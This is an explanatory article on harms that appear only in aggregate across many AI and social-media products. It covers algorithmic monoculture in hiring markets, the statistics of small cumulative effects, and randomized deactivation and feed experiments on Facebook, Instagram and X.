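# Assessing harms that appear only in aggregate across many benign AI deployments

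## How harm can arise when every product passes its own check

Aggregate harm is harm that arises from many AI products or uses together, though each is acceptable alone. These products include feeds that order social media posts, software that ranks job applications and chatbots that draft essays. Developers, auditors and regulators mostly practise product-level evaluation, in which they test one model or product against its own standard, such as an error rate, without considering what else people use. Ecosystem-level analysis is the study of all the systems that a person or population meets in one domain, taken together.

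If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, a tester can reproduce the answer and the company can fix it. This defect is more serious if the chatbot has a million users, but it is still a defect in one product. With aggregate harm, there may be nothing to fix in any single product, and withdrawing one may barely change the outcome.

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, sort harms by whether they appear in a model, in an organisation's use of it, or across society. They find that existing policies mostly target acute risks visible in the model or its use. Part of the reason is that slow harms are hard to study. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that these harms have no single event to investigate, that people bring their own troubles to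 the products they use, and that evaluators must choose an outcome, a baseline and a period before they can measure anything. They add that these difficulties are not evidence that the risk is absent, but neither are they evidence that it is present.

*AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) borrows a comparison with pollution from the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha. Each release of waste from a refinery may do little harm, but the releases together do a lot. US environmental rules from 1979, quoted in a history of the subject by the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), already covered "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over time". The comparison is limited because chemists can measure the concentration of a pollutant in a river, but there is no agreed unit for lost attention or lost originality.

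### Four routes

Exposure can add up across products. Suppose a person uses twelve apps, and each keeps them ten minutes a day longer than they would choose on reflection (design that does this is called attention capture). Ten extra minutes looks harmless in any one company's usage data, but together the apps take two extra hours a day, or about 730 hours a year.

Several products can also fail the same person. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical case with three companies and ten excellent candidates. If all three companies wrongly reject the same two people, each company has a false negative rate of 20%, and those two people get no offers. If each company wrongly rejects a different pair, the rate is still 20% at every company, but everyone gets an offer. An auditor who visited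 only one company could not tell which had happened. A person experiences a systemic failure when every available system gets their case wrong or rejects them. This term is unrelated to "systemic risk", a legal term in the EU's Digital Services Act. One possible cause of systemic failure is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

One person's use of a product can also affect other people. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to give up their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. But they would have paid $24 on average to have the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own, deactivated. Many were using a product they would rather did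 not exist. Students still put a positive value on the existence of map apps, so general distaste for technology does not explain the reversal. However, the sample was self-selected, and only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study.

The last route is the depletion of something people share. Suppose a writing assistant improves every student's essay by suggesting the same few good openings. Each essay is better, but the essays as a group are duller because they are more alike. This is homogenization, a fall in the variety of what a group produces, regardless of individual quality. Or suppose chatbots use news reports to answer questions, so each reader saves a minute by not visiting the news sites. If enough readers do this, the sites lose the income that pays for reporting, and the chatbots then have less to draw on.

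The data an evaluator needs depends on how the harm arises. A log from one person's phone can show exposure adding up, but evaluators can detect coinciding failures only by linking the same applicant's results across firms. To study people's effects on each other, researchers have to change the behaviour of whole groups. To detect depletion, they have to measure the shared stock itself, since every individual user may be better off even as the stock shrinks.

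### The arithmetic of small effects

Researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit for the spread of a measure. Take ten products, each of which lowers average well-being by 0.005 SD, and assume that the effects add. A trial that randomly assigns people to keep or drop a product needs, in each of its two arms, about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. Here d is the effect in SD, 1.96 comes from the customary 5% significance level, and 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For one product d is 0.005, and the trial needs about 628,000 people per arm. For all ten products together d is 0.05, and about 6,300 per arm will do. The combined effect is ten times as large and needs a hundredth of the sample, because d enters the formula squared.

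Suppose each of the ten companies runs an honest trial of its own product with 6,300 people per arm. Each trial has about a 6% chance of a significant result, compared with 5% if the product had no effect. More likely than not, all ten companies will report no significant effect. A trial in which 6,300 people gave up all ten products at once would probably detect the harm, but it would not show which product was responsible.

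A 0.05 SD drop in well-being could be worth detecting across a population, even though it is next to nothing for one person. Suppose that well-being follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that 5% of people fall below a clinical threshold. Lowering everyone's well-being by 0.05 SD would raise that share to about 5.5%, or some 540,000 more people per 100 million. One product alone would add about 52,000.

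This way of thinking comes from public health. *Combating Disease Mongering* recounts Geoffrey Rose's argument that the many people at low risk may give rise to more disease than the few at high risk, so lowering risk across the whole population can achieve more than treating only the people at highest risk. Schmidt (2013), in *Beyond Uncertainty Factors*, reports a well-known calculation by Bernard Weiss, in which a 5-point fall in the mean IQ of 100 million people raises the number scoring below 70 from 6 million to 9.4 million. Those counts do not fit the usual IQ scale, with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, which gives about 2.3 million and 4.8 million. The corrected counts still show that a modest shift in the mean can greatly enlarge the tail.

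These estimates rest on three assumptions, and the assumption of a uniform shift probably matters most. An average fall of 0.05 SD could also mean that 5% of people fall by a full SD and the rest don't change. If those 5% are a random sample, about 1.05 million people per 100 million cross the threshold, roughly twice the earlier figure. All 5 million cross if they start just above the threshold, and none do if they are the happiest 5%. So even a precise measurement of the average effect doesn't determine how many people cross the threshold. Real populations do shift unevenly. *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women*, which uses surveys from 37 low- and middle-income countries, describes large weight gains among the heaviest women and very little change among the lightest.

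The normal curve matters less, though it determines how many people are just above the threshold. The more people there are just above it, the more the same shift would push below it.

The combined effect of several products may not equal the sum of their separate effects, so additivity needs to be tested. If ten apps all disturb the same hour of sleep, a user can lose that hour only once. If such overlap cut the combined effect to 0.02 SD, a trial would need about 39,000 people per arm to detect it, and some 210,000 more people per 100 million would fall below the threshold. Products can also worsen each other's effects, in which case the sum underestimates the combined effect.

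Psychologists disagree about a related claim, that small effects build up over time. The usual example is baseball, where a player's true batting average explains only about 0.3% of the variance in the result of a single at-bat but obviously matters over a season. Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, show that this example makes the claim look stronger than it is, because over many at-bats the predictor and the outcome are the same thing. Most outcomes have other lasting causes, which limit how much any one influence can come to explain. People may also get used to an influence and respond less. Berggren and Flake's mathematics concerns the share of differences between people that a cause explains, so it does not overturn the threshold calculation, but habituation would shrink the 0.005 SD itself. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation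 for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* sensibly argues that anyone who calls a small effect consequential should give evidence, or at least reasoning that could turn out false, since otherwise the same argument would work for any small effect.

Small benefits would add up in the same way. Ten products that each raised well-being by 0.005 SD would lift about 495,000 people per 100 million above the same threshold. If seven of the ten did harm and three did good, the net fall would be 0.02 SD, or about 210,000 people, but an assessor who counted only the harmful seven would report about 370,000. *Meaningful Associations Redux* gives the example of aspirin, which has a correlation of only 0.03 with heart attack risk but is worth taking because it costs little and rarely does harm. Li and colleagues note that repeated use of an AI system can strengthen learning or provide useful support. An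 assessment that sums the harms therefore has to sum the benefits over the same people and products.

### When one person quits and when everyone does

The sample-size formula also implicitly assumes that one participant's actions don't affect anyone else. Y(a, b) denotes a person's outcome, where a is 1 if that person quits a product and 0 if not, and b is the share of other people who quit.

- The individual effect is Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0): this person quits and nobody else does.
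- The population effect is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0): everybody quits.

Researchers average both effects over many people. Interference occurs when b matters, so that one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. The gap between the two effects is then Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), which is how much other people's quitting changes the outcome for someone who has already quit.

The notation simplifies that of Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, who calls the two quantities the effects of local and global interventions. Felton illustrates the difference with a cramped, badly ventilated apartment building full of heavy smokers. If one resident quits, that resident still breathes the others' smoke and benefits only modestly. If everyone quits, each resident benefits far more. Felton says the comparison concerns the structure of the problem and does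 not imply that social media is as harmful as tobacco. A teenager who leaves social media alone may still see posts on friends' phones, catch low moods from friends who still scroll, and miss gatherings that friends arrange online. News outlets that have learned to publish what spreads will also keep doing so.

The students in the TikTok experiment put a price on these two changes. They wanted $55 in compensation to move from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and they would pay $24 to move to something near (1, 1), at least on their own campus.

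Interference can also make the population effect smaller than the individual effect. Suppose one hundred applicants are competing for ten jobs, and a tool can polish their applications. An applicant who uses it gets ahead of the others, so a trial with scattered volunteers finds a clear benefit. If all one hundred use it, there are still only ten jobs, so the average applicant's chance of getting one doesn't improve. The same kind of trial that understates the harm in the smokers' building would overstate the benefit here, and nobody can tell from the individual effect alone which error it is making.

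### What would have happened anyway

Three firms that each wrongly reject 20% of good candidates will sometimes reject the same person by chance. To call such overlap an aggregate harm, an assessor needs a null baseline, which is the result expected if there were no aggregate effect. The simplest baseline assumes that the firms err independently, so the chance that all three reject a given good candidate is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by this expected rate. A ratio of 1 would suggest that the overlap is due to chance. In the example of the ten candidates, 20% had no offer, so the ratio is 25.

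However, a joint rejection rate above the independence baseline is weak evidence of a monoculture. Suppose half the candidates have conventional CVs, which each firm misjudges 5% of the time, and half have unusual ones, which each firm misjudges 35% of the time. The average error is still 20%. Even if the firms share no software and err independently within each half, all three will reject about 2.2% of candidates, which is 2.7 times the baseline.

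Toups and colleagues kept the simple baseline on purpose. They argue that what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another or for a person, so a correction for difficulty would build one observer's abilities into the measure. This is a fair defence if the aim is to count people who are shut out, since a rejected candidate has no job whatever the reason, but it is weaker if the aim is to blame shared algorithms.

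Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much the choice of baseline matters. They analyzed 72 language models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and added question difficulty to the baseline. Much of the apparent excess agreement between models vanished, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But this correction can also hide real similarity between models. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the excess agreement shrank to noise because, with no other models for contrast, the calculation attributed shared mistakes to hard questions. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Because statistics alone can't determine which baseline is right, they advise evaluators to justify one from what they know of the models and check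 whether the finding holds under other reasonable choices.

Readers can therefore check any evidence about aggregate harm for whose outcomes the researchers measured, what they compared those outcomes with, and which products they included. A company's usage data leave out people who never joined, and they may be the ones who lose most from the product's spread. The comparison could be with one person's abstention, a world without the product, or a statistical baseline, and the result can change sign depending on which is used, as it did for the TikTok users. Toups and colleagues compared three commercial systems for each task, so "every system" in their results means those three, and a person whom all three misread might have found a fourth that worked.

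## What formal models predict when many firms use similar algorithms

In a mathematical model, researchers can compare the same labour market with and without a shared hiring algorithm while keeping everything else fixed, something they can't do with a real one. Much of the later work starts from the model in Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021).

### Two firms and one algorithm

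Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can see. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiters, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or using a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives every buyer the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. Total welfare is the combined true value of the two people hired.

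Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding (the star) and two ordinary, and only the star's extra value counts. A firm's own recruiters rank the star first two-thirds of the time, second one-sixth of the time and last one-sixth of the time. The algorithm ranks the star first 80% of the time, second 10% and last 10%. Both rank the two ordinary candidates in random order.

If both firms use their own recruiters, the first firm hires the star with probability 2/3. If it doesn't, the second firm chooses between the star and one ordinary candidate, and it picks the star with probability 3/4. The chance that one of them hires the star is therefore 2/3 + (1/3 × 3/4), or 91.7%. If both firms use the algorithm, the star goes unhired only when the algorithm ranks them last, which happens 10% of the time, so the chance is 90%.

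| Choice of method | Each firm's chance of hiring the star | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 45.8% | 91.7% |
| One uses the algorithm | 54.2% with the algorithm, 40.8% without | 95.0% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45.0% | 90.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whether the other firm goes without it (54.2% against 45.8%) or uses it too (45.0% against 40.8%). So both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than when neither had it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower. The second adoption causes the loss. When the algorithm doesn't rank the star first, a second firm using the same list hires the star only half the time, whereas its own recruiters would have done so three-quarters of the time. A trial at one firm would not have revealed this loss, because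 the first firm to adopt gains more than eight percentage points.

The loss also depends on the algorithm being only somewhat better than the recruiters. In this example, the loss occurs when the algorithm ranks the star first about 73% to 83% of the time, with the remaining probability split evenly. Below that range, the two firms don't both want the algorithm. Above it, the algorithm's extra accuracy outweighs the benefit of a second opinion.

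Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a general version of this result under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is worth more on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires second does better when the firm that hires first is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of recruiter accuracy there is an algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that both firms will adopt, even though their combined hires would be better if both used recruiters.

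Several standard models of ranking errors meet these conditions, but not all do. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a common alternative, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another case, with fifteen candidates and occasional very large errors, the second firm does better by copying its competitor's ranking than by making its own equally accurate one. Kleinberg and Raghavan also calculated only modest losses. Welfare fell by about 4% in one case with three candidates, and each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551 in a case with three firms and four candidates.

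### Many firms, and applicants with preferences

Applicants in that model take whatever job they get. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) lets applicants prefer some firms to others and allows any number of firms. Each firm's estimate of an applicant is the applicant's true value plus a random error. Under monoculture, all firms share the same error for a given applicant, while under "polyculture" each firm draws its own. The resulting matching is stable, meaning that no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to their current match. In this model, all firms use the same cutoff. Each firm makes an offer to every applicant whose estimate exceeds it, and applicants take the offer they like best. The cutoff is set at the level that fills all the jobs.

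Firms do worse under monoculture, and the gap can be large. Under polyculture, an applicant needs only one firm's estimate to be above the bar, so hiring depends on each applicant's highest estimate. With enough firms, luck raises everyone's highest estimate by about the same amount, and differences in real ability decide who gets hired. Together the firms hire almost exactly the strongest applicants, even though each firm's own judgment is poor. Under monoculture, all firms share one estimate of each applicant, so the luck in that estimate affects every firm's decision and adding firms does not correct it.

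This result holds only if very large errors are rare, as they are under the normal curve. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites later work by Peng and Garg in which large errors are common and a market of many independent firms hires more or less at random. The advantage of independence is also smaller with only two firms. In an example from *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), half the applicants are highly productive. If one firm's AI reads CVs and the other's reads cover letters, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% if both read the same document.

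For applicants, Peng and Garg found more in monoculture's favour. Anyone who scores high enough for one firm scores high enough for all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice, whereas under polyculture many people have to settle for a firm further down their list. Monoculture also removes the advantage of applying widely, since another application would only produce the same score. Under polyculture each application is another chance, which favours people who can afford more of them. In US college admissions, students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

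The losers under monoculture are strong applicants who get an unlucky score. They would almost certainly have found a job if many firms had judged them independently, but under monoculture they may get none. The proofs assume that applicants' favourite firms are random. When Peng and Garg simulated markets in which applicants tended to want the same firms, fewer people got their first choice under either system, but the comparison between the systems did not change.

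### A limit on the total loss

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) shows how large the welfare loss can be, which neither earlier model did. It generalises the 2021 model to any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The price of anarchy is the best total welfare that any combination of choices could produce, divided by the worst total that can result when each firm chooses what is best for itself. In the example of the star it is 95/90, or about 1.06. The paper proves that it never exceeds 2, so self-interested firms always get at least half of the best possible total.

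The proof compares the people hired in the best arrangement with those hired when firms choose selfishly. If rival firms in the selfish case have already hired candidates who account for at least half of the best arrangement's value, the selfish total includes that half. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when the firms that want it choose, and they could get at least that much by switching methods. Since no firm gains by switching, the selfish total must already be at least that large.

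The main assumption is that rankings are what the paper calls stochastically consistent, which means that for any two candidates, with everyone else's place held fixed, the ranking is at least as likely to put the better one ahead as behind. Most standard error models satisfy this, but a ranking with a systematic bias against some candidates may not. If the correct order is only guaranteed to be at least (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², which is about 2.6 for δ = 0.2 and 5 for δ = 0.5. With no restriction on the rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

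Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture in markets of this kind does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. That is a reasonable reading of the mathematics, though a guarantee of half the possible value would offer little reassurance without the much smaller losses in the worked cases. The guarantee also requires that no hire has negative value. When Kleinberg and Raghavan allowed for workers who cost more than they produce, they could construct cases in which the best possible total value is positive but the total under monoculture is negative.

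### Who goes without

Total welfare in these models is the summed value of the people hired, so it doesn't show who was left out. Suppose 100 equally able people apply for 90 jobs, and ten of them have career gaps. If every firm uses an algorithm that ranks those ten last, none of them gets a job. Total welfare is the same as if any other ten had missed out, even if the same ten miss out every year.

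Hedden and Raghavan argue that exclusion is nonetheless a poor objection to monoculture. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model.) With a fixed number of jobs, monoculture and polyculture leave the same number of people without work. In their example, three candidates compete for one job at each of two firms, and all rankings are equally likely. A given candidate ends up jobless in 2 of 6 cases if the firms share a ranking and in 12 of 36 if they rank separately, which is one-third either way. They add that polyculture can also be harsh, since someone whom every firm ranks second may get no job, and that a decent algorithm will change its rankings as people gain experience or credentials.

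The odds are equal only if we know nothing about the algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every available algorithm is extremely biased against one group or another, monoculture is certain to exclude an entire group, while polyculture might not. An evaluator with access to the algorithm can check whether it has such a bias.

The argument also depends on the number of places being fixed. The earlier example of three companies and ten candidates had no such limit. Each company made an offer to everyone it judged good enough, so everyone got an offer when the mistakes were scattered. Before treating shared rejections as extra exclusion, an evaluator has to find out whether a place refused to one person goes to another.

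Sharing an algorithm can reduce the number of people hired even when the number of vacancies is fixed. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, modelled firms that share one set of scores and can interview only a few people each. If they all interview the top scorers, they compete for people who can each accept only one job, while other suitable applicants never get an interview. Firms that anticipate this crowding do far better. Such a firm might interview the top and third tenths of applicants but skip the second. When interview slots are very scarce, this approach can make the number of people hired rise almost in proportion to the number of firms, close to what a central planner could achieve. But a firm can't easily learn from its own records which candidates are in demand elsewhere. Even in a simplified case it would need hundreds of observations,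 so the platform that supplies the scores would have to provide this information.

### A market that responds

All of these models either fix prices or leave them out. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which prices change. Fifty shippers, each run by a commercial language model, chose among twenty trucking companies (carriers) every day for thirty days. Each shipper ranked three carriers, and its load went to the first with room. Carriers raised their prices when demand exceeded their capacity and cut them when demand was below it. They received customer ratings only for loads they had carried.

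On day one of five runs with an OpenAI model, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, and the top three carriers together averaged 79%. Models from Anthropic and Google favoured the same carrier in the same market. The top three's share then fell over the first week and settled at about 42%, compared with 18% when shippers chose at random.

Demand spread mainly because trucks filled up, and rising prices determined how fast it spread. In one run the early favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%, and its price reached the permitted maximum by day 13. Shippers who were turned away or put off by the price tried carriers with few or no reviews. One very reliable newcomer, whose first four reviews gave it a rating of 0.25, carried 81 loads and finished with a rating of 0.84. As demand spread, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per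 unit and shippers' net benefit halved.

Ezaki and colleagues also tested remedies. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity cut the top three carriers' share from 46% to 29% (the first figure comes from a larger set of runs) and roughly doubled the shippers' net benefit. Dividing the shippers among three companies' models lowered the share only to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing customer ratings with the carriers' true reliability had no detectable effect on concentration. However, reliability never affected whether a load arrived in this simulation, so shippers lost nothing by ignoring it.

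All fifty shippers used the same prompt template, so the initial crowding is probably close to a worst case. There was also no human comparison group. In the market the researchers describe most fully, the most popular carrier on day one was the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers, and human shippers with the same list might have crowded onto it too.

### What an evaluator can take from the models

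The models imply that the first quantity to measure is the correlation of errors, meaning how often firms misjudge the same people. Agreement between firms is a poor substitute because accurate firms also agree about good candidates. Two firms with different vendors may still make the same mistakes if the vendors trained their models on similar data.

That correlation also determines how many independent decision-makers a market effectively has. If k firms are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have correlation ρ, averaging their judgments gives as much information as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Twenty firms with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent firms, and adding more firms would never raise that number above about 3.3. Counting vendors can also understate how much information a market uses. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, a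 single shared algorithm that averaged every firm's separate estimates chose better candidates than the firms did separately.

The market's response matters just as much. An evaluator would want to know whether places are limited, whether prices move, and whether firms can see where competitors are crowding. It also matters whether people or models make the choices. Ballestero and colleagues rewarded pairs of players for giving different answers to an open question. Pairs of people gave the same answer 4% of the time, while pairs of copies of one language model did so 27% of the time. Firms that delegate hiring to such models may therefore be worse at avoiding each other's choices than Baek and colleagues' strategic firms.

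These models can't show how large the harm is in any actual market, because the modellers choose the numbers that determine it. In the example of the star, raising the algorithm's success rate from 80% to 84% turns the loss into a small gain. Changing the shape of the errors can do the same. An estimate would need measured error correlations between real systems and records of how the same applicants fared at different firms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that most earlier research on hiring algorithms took the employer's perspective and left the algorithms' effect on applicants largely unstudied.

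## Randomized experiments on social media users

Experiments can measure how much a product affects people, which modellers have to assume. Researchers studying social media have mostly paid people to leave a platform or changed what appears in their feeds. They have found mostly small effects, measured in people whose friends kept using the platform as before.

### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. About 1,600 people took part. Those who deactivated scored about 0.09 SD higher on an index of well-being than those who kept their accounts active. They also knew less about current news, and their opinions on policy were 0.10 SD less polarized. Affective polarization, the gap between people's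 feelings about their own party and the other one, fell by 0.06 SD, but that could have been due to chance.

Before the 2020 presidential election, a group of academics ran a much larger version with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes two parallel experiments with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, who all spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% got $150 if they stayed off it for the six weeks before election day. The rest got $25 for staying off for the first week only. Both groups therefore knew they were in a deactivation study, and the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

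The political results appeared first. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) later reported answers to three questions about how often people felt happy, depressed or anxious.

| Effect of leaving, in SD | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional state (higher is better) | +0.060 | +0.041* |
| Political participation | −0.167 | −0.090 |
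| Affective polarization | −0.031* | −0.030* |
| Political knowledge | −0.033* | close to 0* |

The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Participation fell mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Voter turnout barely changed. The small overall change in knowledge combines two larger, opposite changes, since people who left Facebook knew less about recent news (by 0.098 SD) but may have become slightly better at spotting false stories.

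A review of 419 trials found that psychological interventions such as mindfulness improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average. The improvement from leaving Facebook was about 22% as large, and the improvement from leaving Instagram about 15% as large. (The paper prints these two percentages in reverse order.) Effects on some people may also be larger than the average. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD, while the Facebook effect came mostly from people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the subgroup results are tentative.

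Seven earlier trials of quitting social media for at least a week gave a weighted average effect of 0.11 SD, nearly double the Facebook figure. Most had only a few hundred participants. The 2020 estimates are much more precise, but they apply to people who agreed to leave for the money offered. Fewer than 1% of those invited ended up in the study, and the researchers could reweight the sample to resemble regular users only on traits they had measured.

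Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that leaving Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram saved 20 minutes a day, and practically all of it went to other apps. These experiments therefore compare Facebook or Instagram with whatever replaced it. If every minute on any social app did the same harm, a person who swapped 20 minutes of Instagram for 20 minutes of TikTok would feel no better, and the trial would find no effect even though the apps together were harmful. Detecting that harm would require an experiment that took away the whole group of apps.

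*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) applied the same approach to AI. The researchers recruited 625 people and paid the treatment group $40 a week, $80 in total, to stop using AI. They chose a sample large enough to detect effects of 0.3 SD, five times the size of the Facebook effect on emotional state. If 500 people finished and the two groups were equal in size, a simple comparison would be significant only for a measured difference of at least about 0.18 SD. A trial of this size would therefore probably miss an effect as small as Facebook's, and if it did detect one, it would exaggerate it.

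### Changing the feed

The partnership with Meta also altered people's feeds for about three months around the 2020 election. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* covers the three main experiments, each with more than 20,000 participants.

In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. People spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, including more from untrustworthy sources. In another, the team removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, so users saw less political news and learned less of it. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of posts users saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. None of the three changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

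Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues challenged part of the chronological-feed study in a 2024 letter to *Science*. Around the election, Meta had made temporary emergency changes to its normal feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues showed that these changes reduced misinformation in the control group's feed. A reader of the study might therefore conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does, when the emergency measures were responsible. Guess and colleagues replied in the same journal and stood by their findings.

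Because the researchers assigned people at random, the study gives a fair comparison with the feed Meta was running in late 2020, but it can't show how a chronological feed compares with Meta's algorithm in ordinary times. The criticism applies most directly to what people saw, and it doesn't establish that their attitudes would have changed under the usual algorithm. But it also applies to any experiment that uses a live product as its baseline, because the company can change the baseline partway through. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents one later change to the feed.

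Switching off Facebook's algorithm may also have changed so little because the algorithm's earlier effects on users persisted. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment in 2023 that randomly assigned 4,965 users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. X let people choose between the two feeds at the time, so the assignment switched some users and left others on the feed they already had. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on those who had been using it.

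The algorithm led users to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues argue that users keep following these accounts after the algorithm is turned off, so they keep seeing the posts. If that is right, removing a product for a few weeks shows only how much of its effect wears off in that time. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete because users had chosen their original feed. Only about 1,200 had started on the chronological feed, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off affected affective polarization.

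Neither that experiment nor one that changed the ranking itself required X's cooperation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser extension that intercepted their feeds and sent them to a server. There, a language model scored the political posts on eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. The software moved hostile posts down in some volunteers' feeds and added hostile posts to others'.

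The experiment had 1,256 participants and ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three days used for baseline measurements. People whose feeds moved hostile posts down warmed towards the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, while those shown more hostile posts cooled by 2.5 degrees. Both estimates are imprecise (the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the difference had gone by the final survey.

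In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They assigned 9,386 people to either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives and followed them for six months around the 2024 election. Some of the alternatives promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning, or that both Republicans and Democrats would find interesting. Another added news from reliable outlets. On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day and time on Facebook fell by about the same amount, so a company could make its feeds less divisive without losing much business. However, the new feeds were slightly less pleasant to use and did not improve well-being.

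This polarization effect is about the same size as in the 2020 deactivation study, where leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 SD. The 2020 result was also significant at the 5% level (p = 0.049), but not after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes. The two studies differ less in their results than in their conclusions. Allcott and colleagues described the 2020 result as close to zero, whereas Stray and colleagues presented theirs as evidence that better feeds can help.

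Converting the effects into years of rising polarization doesn't settle which description is better. Stray and colleagues found that the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. They equate this with two and a half years of change, since the gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the US. But Allcott and colleagues cite an average rise in affective polarization of 0.021 SD a year, and at that rate 0.027 SD is only about 1.3 years of change.

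### Everyone else stays put

In all these experiments, the people whose accounts or feeds changed were scattered among many millions who carried on as usual. The $150 offer, for example, went to about 5,400 Facebook users. Their friends kept posting, newspapers kept writing headlines for Facebook, and politicians kept campaigning there, so the experiments measure only the effect of changing an individual's own account or feed.

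Stray and colleagues think their six-month experiment was long enough to capture "equilibrium effects", because users usually take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. The experiment covers how each person adapts to a different feed but, as they acknowledge, not what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed.

The population effect also includes how other people's departure affects someone who has already left. Suppose this effect adds to the 0.060 SD improvement from leaving Facebook. If it were +0.05 SD, the population effect would be 0.11 SD, almost twice the individual effect. If it were −0.04 SD, the population effect would be only 0.02 SD, and at −0.10 SD, people would end up 0.04 SD worse off. The experiment is equally consistent with all three, so researchers cannot calculate Facebook's effect on a country by multiplying the experiment's result by the number of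 Facebook users.

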